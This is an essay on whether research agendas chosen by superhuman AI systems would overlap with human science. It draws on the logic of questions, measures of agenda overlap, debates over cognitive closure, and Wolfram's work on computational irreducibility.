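# Would Machine Science and Human Science Ask the Same Questions?

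## What it means for two sciences to ask the same questions

Suppose that AI systems come to do research far beyond human ability and choose for themselves what to study. Their questions might largely coincide with those human scientists ask, include them as a small part of a much larger set, or have nothing in common with them. These outcomes are hard to tell apart because two sets of questions can match almost perfectly on one reasonable measure and hardly at all on another. Whether two questions count as the same also depends on how specifically we describe them.

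Machine science is research in which AI systems choose the questions as well as find the answers. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) distinguish the use of AI as a tool from science that machines conduct autonomously. The successes they begin with are examples of AI as a tool. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, answered a question that structural biologists had already posed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The idea goes back at least to 1965. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes a passage from that year in which the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including the design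 of machines. A superintelligence would presumably also be better than people at choosing what to investigate, but what counts as better depends on the standard used, and it may not apply the same standard as people.

Whether people would benefit from machine research, be able to follow it, or even recognise it as research depends on how much its questions overlap with those of human science. One of these can be true without the others. In a one-page story that Ted Chiang wrote for *Nature* in 2000, and that a blog republished as *The Evolution of Human Science* (2014), enhanced "metahumans" dominate experimental work and increasingly share their findings only by "digital neural transfer". The journals are left with secondhand accounts in human language, which puzzle even the most brilliant ordinary scientists. Nobody in the story denies the benefits of the new science. Some ordinary scientists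 quit, and the rest turn to interpreting the metahumans' work.

Krenn and Champion believe we are close to such a world, and Krenn's own work provides an example. With the physicists Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, he used AI algorithms to design gravitational-wave detectors, which hundreds of researchers had worked on for twenty to thirty years. The algorithms found more than a dozen new designs that are more sensitive, at least in theory. The researchers could check the designs by calculation, but after half a year of analysis they still did not understand the general idea that made them work. Humans had chosen the question, though, so people can share a question with a machine and still not understand its answer. An answer that baffles people is therefore poor evidence that machines are working on different questions.

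Recognition could fail in a more basic way, because people can't easily tell a discovery from a malfunction when a machine answers a question that no person has asked, in terms that no person uses. Krenn and Champion worry about the opposite problem, blind spots, which are parts of the space of possible research that artificial scientists leave unexplored because of hidden biases in their architecture or badly chosen objectives. To notice a blind spot, people need a list of questions to compare with the machine's, and a rule for deciding when two questions match.

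### What a question is

In 1976, the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel treated a question as an abstract thing and an interrogative sentence as notation for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* takes their account as a starting point. On this view, a physicist writing English and an AI system passing strings of numbers to its copies could be asking the same question, even if their notations look nothing alike.

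A question, as an abstract object, is identified by what counts as an answer to it. The logician Charles Hamblin wrote in 1958 that "Knowing what counts as an answer is equivalent to knowing the question" (quoted in Wiśniewski 2015, *Semantics of Questions*). In *Questions in Montague English* (1973), he described a question as setting up a choice between the propositions that count as its answers. An answer in this sense need not be true. "Jimmy Carter was President" and "Gerald Ford was President" are both answers to "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?", though only the first is correct. It is also true that the President was over three inches tall, but most theorists would say that this doesn't answer the question. Belnap and Steel call the right kind of reply a direct answer, which "completely, but just completely" answers the question.

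Questions also carry assumptions. On Belnap and Steel's definition, a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. The question about 1978 presupposes that the USA had exactly one President in that year. Someone who replies that it had none gives what logicians call a corrective answer, which rejects the assumption behind all the direct answers instead of choosing one of them. A question with a false presupposition has no true direct answer. For example, "What is the greatest natural number?" is grammatical, but no research could find a direct answer to it because there is no greatest natural number.

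A research question is a request for information that has presuppositions, a range of possible answers and some way of looking for the right one. Having a way of looking for the answer separates research from idle wondering. The definition doesn't require a particular method, so two laboratories can pursue the same question with different instruments. A research agenda is the set of questions that an inquirer or a community pursues, weighted by the effort spent on each.

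### When two questions are one

In the logic of questions, two questions count as the same, or "equipollent", when their direct answers can be paired one to one so that the two answers in each pair imply each other. Wiśniewski credits this condition mainly to the Polish logician Tadeusz Kubiński. A question presupposes whatever all its direct answers imply, so equipollent questions have the same presuppositions. Therefore, if one inquirer's question rests on an assumption that the other's does not, they are asking different questions, however similar the wording.

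Hamblin also described a looser relation, in which one question settles another if each answer to the first lets us deduce some answer to the second. "In which year did the volcano last erupt?" settles "Did it last erupt before 1900?", but the second does not settle the first. For people hoping to benefit from machine science, whether its questions settle human ones may matter more than whether they are the same. An AI system that never takes up a human question might still settle it while working on another. But a result can imply a cure for a disease without anyone having worked out the cure, and if the deduction is long enough, people may need the machine to make it.

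Wording is most misleading when a question begins with "why". The philosopher Bas van Fraassen took a why-question to consist of a fact to explain, a set of alternatives to contrast it with, and a relation that determines what sort of reason would be relevant. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy about the northern hemisphere, "Why do birds go south for the winter?" can mean why birds, rather than mammals or reptiles, go south, or why birds go south rather than north or west.

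The choice of contrast can even decide whether a question has an answer. Suppose untreated syphilis leads to paresis (a form of paralysis) in some patients purely by chance. John and nine others have untreated syphilis, and only John develops paresis. The question of why he developed it and the other nine didn't has no answer, because chance alone decided who would. But we can explain why John developed it when Bill and Sarah, who never had syphilis, didn't, because he had syphilis and they did not. A human team and an AI system could both report that they were studying why John fell ill while asking these two different questions, only one of which has an answer.

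Mathematics raises a different problem. A widely used theory, due to the logicians Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof, treats a question as a way of dividing all possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. Because a mathematical truth holds in every possible world, any yes-or-no question of pure mathematics puts all the worlds in a single group. The theory therefore counts all such questions as the same, including whether there are infinitely many twin primes and whether seven is odd. Finer-grained theories avoid this by also distinguishing questions by their structure. But some of them draw distinctions too fine for comparing research agendas, such as separating "Is the door open?" from "Is the door open or closed?" because only the first can be answered "yes".

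Sharing a question may also be a matter of degree. *Hamblins zweites Fragen-Postulat aus inferentialistischer Sicht* (2014), a reassessment of Hamblin's dictum, identifies the propositional content of a question with its presuppositions and concludes that a question can be understood to a greater or lesser degree. If that is right, a human reader could partly share a machine's question, the way a student partly understands what a seminar is about.

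### One puzzle at two grains

Whether two sciences ask the same question can depend on how coarsely the question is described, as dark matter shows. Astronomers measure more gravity in and around galaxies than the visible matter would produce if the accepted laws of gravity hold. The usual short name for this puzzle is "What is dark matter?" If an AI system studied the same measurements, its question and the human question would be the same when described coarsely, as "What accounts for the extra gravity?"

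At a finer level of detail, human physicists ask whether the missing matter consists of axions, hypothetical very light particles, with a mass in some particular range. They also ask whether a heavier particle will leave a trace in a tank of liquid xenon, and whether black holes from the early universe could make up the difference. All these questions presuppose some unseen matter. Suppose that the AI system asks how a quantity that no physicist has ever defined varies across a galaxy, and that none of its questions presuppose unseen matter. Then no answer to a question on one side is equivalent to an answer on the other, and the two sciences share no questions at this level of detail.

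Whether two sciences ask the same questions depends on how specifically the questions are described, and both broad and narrow descriptions are accurate. All inquirers share a question as broad as "How does the world work?", but even two human laboratories in the same building share none once the questions specify the detector, the mass range and the month. A claim that machine and human questions coincide, or don't, therefore means little until someone specifies the level of detail. A sensible check is to compare two groups of human scientists at the same level. If physicists in two countries share 30% of their questions, a 25% overlap between physicists and machines is not unusual.

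The example also shows that people can learn a great deal from a machine's inquiry even when the two share no fine-grained questions. If the machine's undefined quantity turns out to explain all the extra gravity, people have the answer to their coarse question. They also learn that their fine questions rested on a mistake, because there was no particle to find.

### Askable, reachable, pursued

Two inquirers can differ in any of three nested sets of questions. The askable questions are those an inquirer can formulate at all. The reachable questions are the askable ones it would arrive at with its time and resources. The pursued questions are the reachable ones it chooses to work on.

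A mind is cognitively closed to a concept if its structure keeps it from grasping that concept however long it tries. Cognitive closure limits the questions a mind can ask, and even an infinite set of askable questions can leave out almost all questions. Wiśniewski notes that if every set of statements counted as a question, a language with infinitely many statements would have more questions than sentences to express them. This is because all the sentences can be put in a list, while Cantor's diagonal argument proves that no list can hold all the sets. Theorists mostly avoid this result by counting only some sets as questions. Where the result applies, it applies to machines as well as people, since an AI system that works in the same kind of language also has too few sentences to express every question.

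The questions an inquirer can reach depend on what they already accept. Someone who learns that Peter's father is either John or George can ask which of them it is, but someone who has never heard of either man can't. The cognitive availability of an idea, meaning how well placed researchers are to think of it given their past work, therefore differs between communities even when their members are equally clever.

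A simple rule is enough to describe which reachable questions an inquirer pursues. The inquirer pursues a question when its value, multiplied by the chance of answering it, exceeds the value of the resources needed to try, measured in the same units. A question's value includes whatever makes the inquirer want the answer (the philosopher Philip Kitcher writes of a question's significance). If a question is worth 500 and human scientists have a 1% chance of answering it using resources worth 20, their expected return is only 5, so they don't pursue it. An AI system that gives the answer the same value, but has a 50% chance of finding it using resources worth 2, has an expected return of 250 and pursues the question.

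Suppose an AI system values every answer exactly as humans do, has at least as good a chance of finding it, and needs no more resources to try. Under this rule, any open question that passes the test for humans also passes it for the system, because the expected return is at least as high. Greater ability, with the same values, can therefore only add open questions to the list. If a machine agenda leaves out a question that humans pursue, the system may value the answer less, may find the question harder (for example, because the research needs volunteers who trust the researcher), or may already have the answer.

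This result can fail when resources are limited. Suppose each hour of computing spent on a human question returns 5 and uses resources worth 1, so the question easily passes the test. If the system has only a thousand hours, and enough other questions to fill them that return 50 an hour, it never gets to the human question. Counting the value of forgone research against the human question rescues the rule. But a more capable system may give up more by working on that question, because its other research is more valuable, so it could neglect human questions even if it had human values.

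### Measuring the overlap

Once the grain and the two agendas are fixed, there are three natural ways to put a number on what they share.

Containment is the share of one agenda's questions that also appear in the other, so it depends on which agenda is being measured. If the human agenda has 1,000 questions, the machine agenda has 1,000,000, and 900 questions are in both, then containment of the human agenda is 90%. Containment of the machine agenda is only 0.09%, or about one question in 1,100. The same two lists can therefore be described as sharing almost all their questions or as almost disjoint.

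Jaccard overlap treats the two agendas alike, dividing the number of shared questions by the number of different questions that appear in at least one agenda. In the example, there are 900 shared questions and 1,000 + 1,000,000 − 900 = 1,000,100 different questions, so the overlap is about 0.0009. With lists of such unequal length, it could not have exceeded 0.001, so the low figure mostly reflects the difference in size.

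Jaccard overlap is also blind to the distinction that people would care about most. Consider two cases:

- Humans pursue 1,000 questions and machines pursue 1,000,000, including every one of the human questions. Jaccard overlap is 0.001.
- Humans pursue 1,000 questions and machines pursue another 1,000, with two in common. Jaccard overlap is again 0.001, to three decimal places.

A machine agenda can look just as foreign to someone browsing it whether it includes every question people want answered, along with a great many others, or almost none of them. The share of human questions that machines also work on distinguishes these cases, since it is close to 100% in the first and close to zero in the second. Strict disjointness, where the agendas share no question at all, is a very strong claim because a single shared question refutes it. When the worry is about human benefit, the relevant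 figure is the share of human questions that machines also work on. When the worry is whether people could find their way around in machine science, it is the share of machine questions that people also ask.

Counting questions ignores how much effort each science puts into them. Effort-weighted overlap corrects for this by taking the smaller of the two sciences' shares of effort for each question or field, then adding these up.

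| | Field A | Field B | Field C | Field D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human effort | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Share of machine effort | 10% | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Smaller of the two | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The overlap is 20%. Counting fields would make the two sciences look more similar, because machines work in two of the three fields where humans work, and the Jaccard overlap is two out of four, or 50%.

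Dividing fields more finely can lower effort-weighted overlap or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it, so a coarse figure is an upper limit on every finer one. For example, if all the human work in field A is experimental and all the machine work there is theoretical, splitting the field along that line reduces its contribution from 10% to nothing. Measures based on counts, by contrast, can rise. If humans pursue two broad topics and machines pursue only one of them, containment of the human agenda is 50%. Dividing the shared topic into nine questions, all of them shared, and leaving the other topic whole raises containment to 90%, although nobody has changed what they do.

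Shares of effort can also mislead because they leave out the total amount of research. If machines in the example do a thousand times as much research as humans, the 10% of it that goes to field A is 250 times the human effort there. The effort-weighted overlap would still be 20%, but machines would be doing far more work than humans on two of the main human problems and none on field C.

All three measures depend on the period they cover. A very fast system might take up every open human question in its first month, answer them, and move on. A year later, its current agenda would not overlap with the human one, even though the list of everything it had ever pursued would include the whole human agenda.

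### Which human agenda?

So far "the human agenda" has meant the questions people are working on now, which is the easiest version to observe but the least revealing. A natural philosopher of 1700 could not have asked what dark matter is, because almost everything the question presupposes was still unknown. Most of today's human physics is foreign to the agenda of 1700. If machine science differed from the present human agenda by a similar amount, that might show only that it was further along.

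For many purposes, a better comparison is the unaided agenda, meaning the questions humans would have pursued over a long period if no machine had done research for them. Nobody can observe this agenda, because once AI systems publish results, human scientists read them and choose their later questions partly in response. Any overlap measured after that would overstate how much the two agendas would have agreed if they had developed separately.

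One can also ask which questions humans would take up if they had unlimited time but the same minds. Accidents of history and lack of money would then no longer rule out any questions. The only questions left out would be those humans couldn't ask and those they could ask but would never care to.

The answer depends heavily on which of these is chosen. Suppose, with invented figures, that 900 of the million machine questions from before are on the present human agenda, 150,000 are on the unaided one and 990,000 are on the one humans would have with unlimited time. Containment of the machine agenda is then 0.09%, 15% or 99%. Someone who calls these machines alien and someone who calls them merely early could both be right about the 990,000 questions. They would disagree about the other 10,000, and about whether human minds, or only human interests, keep people from ever asking them.

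## Questions that human minds might be unable to ask

Many differences between a human agenda and a machine one would shrink if people had more time, more money or other interests. A difference in what each side is able to ask would not. If human minds are cognitively closed to some concepts and an AI system isn't, the system could work on questions that no person could ever formulate. This is the strongest argument for expecting the two sciences to have nothing in common, and it runs as follows:

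1. Human minds have a fixed structure, which evolution gave them.
2. A mind with such a structure can't form certain concepts.
3. Some true theories about the world need those concepts.
4. A machine with a different structure could have them.
5. The machine could therefore ask questions that humans can't.

Philosophers have mostly argued about the first three steps, usually without machines in mind. The philosopher Owen Flanagan named those who think people cannot reach the answers to some deep questions "new mysterians", after a rock band.

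### The case for closure

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides what people don't know into problems, which minds like ours could solve, and mysteries, which they could not. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, gives heredity as an example of a problem, since it was solved once Crick and Watson had worked out the structure of DNA. Chomsky reasons from how children learn language. They settle on a grammar after hearing a limited sample of speech that fits countless other grammars, and he explains this by an innate structure that restricts the grammars they consider. A creature with a different innate structure might speak a language that no human child could learn. He supposes that scientists depend on a similar "science-forming faculty", which leads them from limited evidence to some theories and keeps them away from others. On this view, the built-in leanings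 that limit science also make it possible, because a mind without them could not get from limited evidence to a theory.

The philosopher Colin McGinn coined the term "cognitive closure" and tried to identify a particular mystery. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), he says that armadillos are closed to arithmetic and monkeys presumably to electrons. He thinks that some natural property of the brain, which he labels P, explains how the brain produces consciousness, and that people are closed to P. He considers each way they might reach it:

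- **Introspection** shows us our experiences, but nothing about how they depend on the brain.
- **Perception** shows us the brain as an object in space, and McGinn thinks no spatial property could make the link to consciousness intelligible.
- **Inference** takes scientists beyond what they perceive, but only as far as the data require. They arrived at molecules by imagining very small versions of ordinary objects. Physical data about the brain call for physical explanations, so they never force anyone to introduce P.

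McGinn adds that greater intelligence alone wouldn't help. Our descendants could have frontal lobes of any size and still fail if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. Success would take a different kind of mind, perhaps one that thought about brains the way we think about numbers.

Thomas Nagel illustrates closure in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by describing people whose mental age stays at nine all their lives. They can talk and think about many things, but they'll never understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If one of them guessed that the world had aspects none of them could conceive, the guess would be correct. Nagel sees no reason why ordinary adults couldn't be in the same position relative to some other kind of mind.

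In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert (2022) asks whether humans lack mental tools as basic as questions and answers, just as a paramecium, a single-celled organism, lacks the notion of a question. He sees a possible sign of such a limit in the form of human mathematics. Every proof is a finite series of statements, and every statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Human conversation has the same form. Reality may happen to fit the format our ancestors used for conversation, but Wolpert thinks it at least as likely that people notice only the parts that fit. Similarly, an ant that could describe the world only in pheromone trails might conclude that they describe it well, because it would notice only what they can describe.

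Wolpert also offers a much weaker, statistical argument. As far as we can tell, every other species that has ever lived lacks the abilities needed to understand physical reality in full, so we should expect to lack them too. He uses Laplace's law of succession, under which something that has turned out the same way *n* times in a row has a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of doing so again. With a billion species, the chance that humans are an exception is about one in a billion. But no other species can do calculus either, so the same formula would make it nearly certain that humans can't. Since we differ from other species in whatever lets us do calculus, their limits are a poor guide to ours.

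### Unable to ask, unable to conceive the answer, unable to find it

These authors describe different failures, only one of which would give a machine questions that people can't ask. In the 1960s the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger distinguished two ways of being stuck on a question. In what he called a p-predicament, a person thinks the question has a right answer but sees decisive objections to every answer they can think of. In a b-predicament, the right answer is one they can't think of.

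One of Bromberger's examples is the question of why a kettle hums just before the water boils. A person who rejects every explanation that occurs to them is in a p-predicament. If they also can't conceive the true explanation (bubbles form at the hot bottom of the kettle and collapse in the cooler water above), they are in a b-predicament as well. A person who is happy with a false explanation and can't conceive the true one is in only a b-predicament, and doesn't feel that anything is missing. McGinn relies heavily on our bafflement about consciousness, but bafflement is at best a sign of a p-predicament, and people may feel none where their minds are most deeply closed.

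Ordinary ignorance differs from both of these. Someone who doesn't know the height of Kilimanjaro can think of the right number, along with many wrong ones, but can't tell which is right. Much of what science can never settle is like this. Wolpert sets aside the number of cells in a particular dinosaur, events inside black holes, and Gödel's theorems because in each case we can say what we don't know.

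McGinn's cases are b-predicaments. He says that a mind can appreciate a problem without being able to formulate its solution. His later list of mysteries includes consciousness, the self, free will, meaning and knowledge, all of which philosophers have asked about for centuries. If an AI system solved them, it would be answering human questions. Similarly, Nagel's nine-year-olds can ask why the sky is blue, as adults do, although only the adults could follow the full answer.

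A b-predicament does make some questions unaskable if we distinguish questions more finely. People who can't form the concept of P can't ask, in those terms, whether P weakens during sleep, though a machine with the concept could. They can still ask whether "whatever property of the brain explains consciousness" weakens during sleep. This differs slightly from the machine's question, because it presupposes that exactly one property explains consciousness and the machine's question may not. Still, anyone who knew that P was that property could use the answer to either question to settle the other. People who could reach a question only by description would have a partial but substantial grasp of it.

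A question is therefore completely out of human reach only if no description people can give identifies its subject. Wolpert's examples come closest, but he weakens them by suggesting that some of what physicists now call random might look orderly to a more capable mind. If so, people can already ask what determines those outcomes, even if they can't ask it in that mind's terms.

### Minds with tools

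Replies to the argument first question its claim that human minds have a fixed structure. Brains have changed little in 40,000 years, but people no longer think with brains alone. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) imagine alien anthropologists visiting the Earth 40,000 years ago. Because humans evolved among medium-sized, slow-moving objects in weak gravity, the visitors conclude that they will never understand curved space-time unless their biology changes. Humans later worked out the theory with the same biology, using writing, mathematics, instruments and the work of many generations of colleagues.

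McGinn compared the limits of thought to those of the human body, which is good at walking, passable at swimming and unsuited to flying. Vlerick points out that people do fly, in aeroplanes. He thinks that establishing closure would require showing that no possible tool could make up for our biological limits. Nobody has shown this, and it's hard to see how anyone could, because we may be as unable to foresee future tools as Aristotle was to foresee Einstein's.

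Wolpert accepts that tools have enormously enlarged human abilities, but he doubts that they have given us any wholly new *kind* of ability. He thinks our original abilities may constrain everything we build on them. Curved space-time is a problem for this view only if it counts as new in kind, and neither side has a good test for that. Wolpert could say that the theory is one more finite string of symbols.

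The historical record also favours the optimists more than it should, because it consists of ideas that once seemed inconceivable and that people later learned to handle. If our tools had failed to give us some concept, we wouldn't know what we had missed, so the failure would not appear in any history of science. Boudry and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that framing a supposedly unanswerable question starts the inquiry that might answer it. This is a good reply to McGinn, who frames his question, but it doesn't apply to questions that nobody can frame. Vlerick himself claims only that biological constraints don't *entail* closure, and allows that some aspects of the world may turn out to be beyond us.

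The argument that some questions are closed to human minds also depends on what counts as a tool. If a person and the AI system they consult count as one extended mind, then any question the system can formulate is open to that mind, and the argument fails by definition. The person might still be unable to understand what the system was working on.

### Universal explainers and universal computers

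The physicist David Deutsch accepts that minds have a structure but denies that ours puts any concept out of reach. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people universal explainers, meaning that they could come to understand anything any mind could. He compares people to computers. An adding machine can only add, but a machine that passes a fairly low threshold of flexibility can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks people passed a similar threshold when they became able to invent and criticise explanations. Other minds might be faster than ours or have more memory, but people can increase their own speed and memory. Boudry and colleagues draw a similar comparison, but only as a possibility worth considering.

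One can use the comparison to argue directly against closure. With enough paper and patience, a person can carry out any computer program by hand. If an AI system's thinking consists of running a program, a person could go through every step, including those that pose the supposedly inaccessible question. So no machine thought would be closed to people.

This doesn't work, because carrying out the steps of a thought is not the same as having it. John Searle made the point in 1980 with his Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces sensible replies without understanding them. Someone working through an AI system's program by hand would at some point write down digits that encoded the machine's question, without knowing that they were a question. At one operation a second, they would also need about 32 million years to do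 what a fast machine, running at a million billion operations a second, does in one second.

Deutsch could reply that a person whose own brain ran the program would understand it. That may be right, but if the brain had to be rebuilt to run the program, the result would be a machine mind in a human skull. Deutsch would still call it a person, but the worry about closure was about people with minds like ours.

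Asking a question requires more than computation, but less than the mysterians tend to suppose. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish having a true theory of something from grasping that theory intuitively. Quantum mechanics describes particles in superpositions, as if one particle were in two places at once. Perhaps nobody will ever find this intuitive, but physicists still use Schrödinger's equation to predict what particles will do, and they know which experiments bear on it. Mathematicians can likewise work out that a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces, though they can't picture one.

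Unlike the person copying digits, who knows only the rules, the physicist knows what the theory is about and can use it to pose new questions, even without an intuitive sense of how it could be true. That kind of understanding is enough for research. Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn shows, at most, that we would find the true theory of consciousness bewildering. Even if we did, we could still ask questions.

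Deutsch may still be right that human explanation is universal. But the proof that universal computers exist concerns what a machine can compute, and there is no comparable proof for human explanation. His view and the mysterians' both remain conjectures. To decide between them, we would need to know exactly how our biology constrains scientific theories. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, notes that this is still unclear.

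### One world, several ways of describing it

Even if people cannot grasp some concepts, it doesn't follow that any true theory needs those concepts. Vlerick imagines two creatures that keep track of points in space. One uses a pair of coordinates. The other divides space into frames, divides each frame into smaller frames, and identifies a point by the smallest frame that contains it. Neither can think in the other's way, but both can locate the same point as precisely as they like.

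If two inquirers, one using coordinates and the other using frames, both wondered where a fly was, they would be asking the same question by logicians' standard, because each answer in either system would imply an answer in the other. An AI system's concepts could therefore remain permanently foreign to people even if its questions were familiar ones in another notation.

How often this happens depends on the world as well as on the minds. Vlerick's two creatures divide up the same space, and their systems match because each can describe every point in it. A creature that could register only left and right would have no equivalent for half of what the others know. McGinn thinks people are in that position, because we understand things by breaking them into parts and finding laws for how the parts combine, and consciousness can't be understood that way. Vlerick doubts that all human science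 works this way, and cites economics and epidemiology, which rely on statistics, as apparent exceptions.

### Whether a machine could have the missing concepts

Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) attacks the idea of concepts that we could never translate into our own. A set of concepts goes with a language, he argues, so a wholly foreign set would require a language that we couldn't translate. To regard signals as a language, we have to think of its sentences as true or false. Our best account of what makes a language's sentences true, developed by the logician Alfred Tarski, pairs each sentence with a translation in a language we already understand. So we can't make sense of a language that is largely true but untranslatable. If every attempt to translate a machine's output failed, we would have no grounds for saying that it expressed concepts, and therefore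 none for saying that it asked questions.

Nagel invented his nine-year-olds partly as a reply to this argument. One of them could use Davidson's reasoning to argue that no concepts lie beyond what nine-year-olds can translate, and he would be wrong. What we can make sense of therefore seems a poor guide to what exists. An AI system may also be able to translate everything we say into its own terms but not everything it thinks into ours.

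Davidson's argument is stronger when applied to partial differences. To interpret anyone, he says, we have to assume that they agree with us about a great deal, because otherwise we can't work out what they are talking about. An AI system might forecast the weather using 1,000 terms, of which people manage to translate 900. The other 100 appear only in combination with one another, and the forecasts get worse when the system stops using them. Understanding the 900 would give us good reason to think that the other 100 also mean something to do with weather. Davidson's argument therefore allows for a science that we can only partly understand, though we could never recognise something as a science if it had nothing in common with ours.

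Even if such concepts exist, greater ability might not give a machine access to them. Wolpert's worry about finite strings of symbols applies to every digital computer, since its programs, data and internal states are all finite strings. If finite strings keep us from conceiving of most of reality, they also keep an AI system running on digital chips from doing so. Wolpert does expect our successors, including AI systems, to conceive of more than we can. But one of the possible ways he lists to get past the limits of finite strings is to use computers more powerful than any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of what a computer can do), and nobody has shown that one could be built.

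On McGinn's account, a machine that learned about brains from scans and behaviour would be as stuck as we are, because it too would form its concepts from perception. Today's language models learn largely from human writing, so their concepts may be similar to ours even though their structure is very different. Even AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without studying human games, used some concepts that grandmasters could learn. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that every mind has a structure that rules out some thoughts. If he was right, an AI system has blind spots too, and whether they differ from ours depends on how it was made.

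### A theory too long for anyone to hold in mind

A theory too vast for any one person to take in is usually not a case of closure, although it looks like one. People often picture a superintelligence's science as such a theory. If it filled 100 million pages, each of which a trained person could understand, one reader at 50 pages a day would need about 5,500 years to read it. 5,500 readers could cover it in a year, and between them they would have understood every page.

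Something like this already happens on a small scale. Boudry and colleagues say that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though the scientific community as a whole does. Nobody concludes from this that the Higgs boson is beyond human understanding. Boudry and colleagues also doubt that human inquiry will ever reach a point where it cannot continue. They expect it to be more like crossing a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the last.

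The readers could ask questions about the long theory, too, because asking about something usually requires much less than understanding it completely. If page 60 million defines a quantity by building on everything before it, someone who has read only the chapter containing that page can ask whether the quantity stays constant over time, and leave the full definition to colleagues. Vlerick discusses several cases of such reliance. A colour-blind man can sort red things from others by asking his wife, and someone who can't recognise an elm can rely on a botanist.

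A theory that couldn't be divided up would be a harder case. People can keep only about seven items in mind at once. If each step of the theory depended on the interaction of 10,000 quantities, and no grouping of them made sense on its own, dividing the pages among readers would achieve little. Each reader would have a list of symbols they didn't understand, much like the man in Searle's room. They could still ask what the theory predicts and use a computer to work out the answer. Some processes may have no shortcut, so the computer would have to simulate every step. That could take a lot of computation, but it wouldn't stop people from asking the question.

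Length does make people less likely to come up with these questions by themselves, even though they could ask them. Nobody would think to ask about the quantity on page 60 million without the first 59,999,999 pages, which human scientists might never have written.

### Some unshared questions

If every step of the argument is correct, a suitably built machine could ask some questions that people couldn't. We can't tell from the argument how many. There might be three, or they might make up nearly everything the machine could ask.

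The argument from closure also concerns only what each side is able to ask, while agendas depend on what each chooses to pursue. An AI system that could think about things closed to us could presumably still ask whether there are infinitely many twin primes, and the agendas would overlap if both sides pursued even one such question. They would be disjoint only if the system ignored every question that people work on. That would depend on what the system values or how it spends its time, which the argument doesn't address.

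Closure could also prevent a machine from asking some questions that humans ask. McGinn holds that one can't form the concept of an experience without having experiences of that kind, which is why people can't conceive of what echolocation is like for a bat. He remarks that a creature without consciousness wouldn't properly appreciate the mind-body problem. An AI system with no experiences might therefore be unable to ask what makes one pain worse than another, except by description, as people do with P. This too would affect only some questions.

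Even if nearly all of a machine's questions used concepts that people can't grasp, it could still ask every question that people ask. People couldn't list the questions they are unable to ask. Wolpert ends his essay by proposing that we ask our more capable successors, and an AI system might indeed report that most of its questions were beyond us. We could partly check such a report by having the system try to teach people the concepts. Any question that a student learned to ask would come off the list. The remaining questions might be beyond people, or the system might not yet have found a good way to explain them.

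## Questions that humans could ask but would never reach

Julius Caesar could not have asked whether his sword contained tungsten. In *The Reach of Ignorance*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher (2009) points out that Caesar had enough brain power for the question. A modern schoolteacher could have explained it to him in an afternoon, but he lacked the concept because chemists would not isolate the metal for another eighteen centuries.

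Many of a machine's questions might be ones that people could understand if someone explained them, but would never arrive at alone. There may be too many questions to get through, earlier discoveries may have led people to other questions, or the answers may be worth less than the work of finding them. Human and machine research agendas could therefore diverge even if people could understand every concept.

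### More questions than anyone could work through

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram has studied very simple programs for more than four decades. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he describes a 1981 experiment in which he listed all the rules called elementary cellular automata and ran each one on a computer. Each rule produces rows of black and white cells, one below another. The colour of each new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns black or white to each colouring, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

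Under rule 30, a new cell is black if exactly one of the three cells above it is black, or if the left one is white and the other two are black. Otherwise it is white. Starting from a single black cell, with 1 for black and 0 for white, the first five rows are:

```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

Parts of this pattern are easy to predict. The leftmost cell is always black, because the three cells above it are always white, white and black. From the third row on, the second cell is always black, the third is always white, and the fourth alternates between white and black. So anyone can work out that the fourth cell of the millionth row is black without computing the rows in between.

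No comparable shortcut is known for the middle column, which looks random. To find the middle cell of the millionth row by following the rule, a computer has to work out about half a trillion earlier cells. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn what it will do is to go through essentially all its steps. The left edge of rule 30 is what he calls a pocket of reducibility, a feature of an irreducible process that is predictable with much less work. Nobody has proved that the middle column is irreducible. Wolfram thinks irreducible processes are common in nature as well as in computers.

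Stephen Wolfram argues that every computationally irreducible process, meaning one whose outcome can generally be found only by running each step, contains infinitely many pockets of reducibility where shortcuts exist. Each pocket is a possible discovery, and no general method finds them all, so discoveries never run out. Greater intelligence wouldn't change this. His Principle of Computational Equivalence, which is a conjecture, holds that almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can carry out computations as sophisticated as any other system's. An AI system could therefore find pockets that people had missed, but it would have no general way to skip ahead. If Wolfram is right, machine science would also leave most questions unreached.

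An infinite supply of questions means little, because trivial questions can provide one. "What colour is the middle cell of row *n*?" gives a question for every whole number, and Wolfram doesn't expect people to care about most of what simple programs do. It matters more that even quite small parts of the space are very large. Allowing three colours instead of two raises the number of rules from 256 to 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. Someone who looked at one rule every second would need about 240,000 years to see them all. If two inquirers each picked 1,000 of these rules at random, the chance that they had any in common would be about one in 7.6 million.

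But inquirers don't pick questions at random. Wolfram began with the 256 simplest rules, and an AI system that also began with the simplest rules would study the same ones. A huge space of questions lets two agendas differ, but something else has to lead the inquirers to different parts of it.

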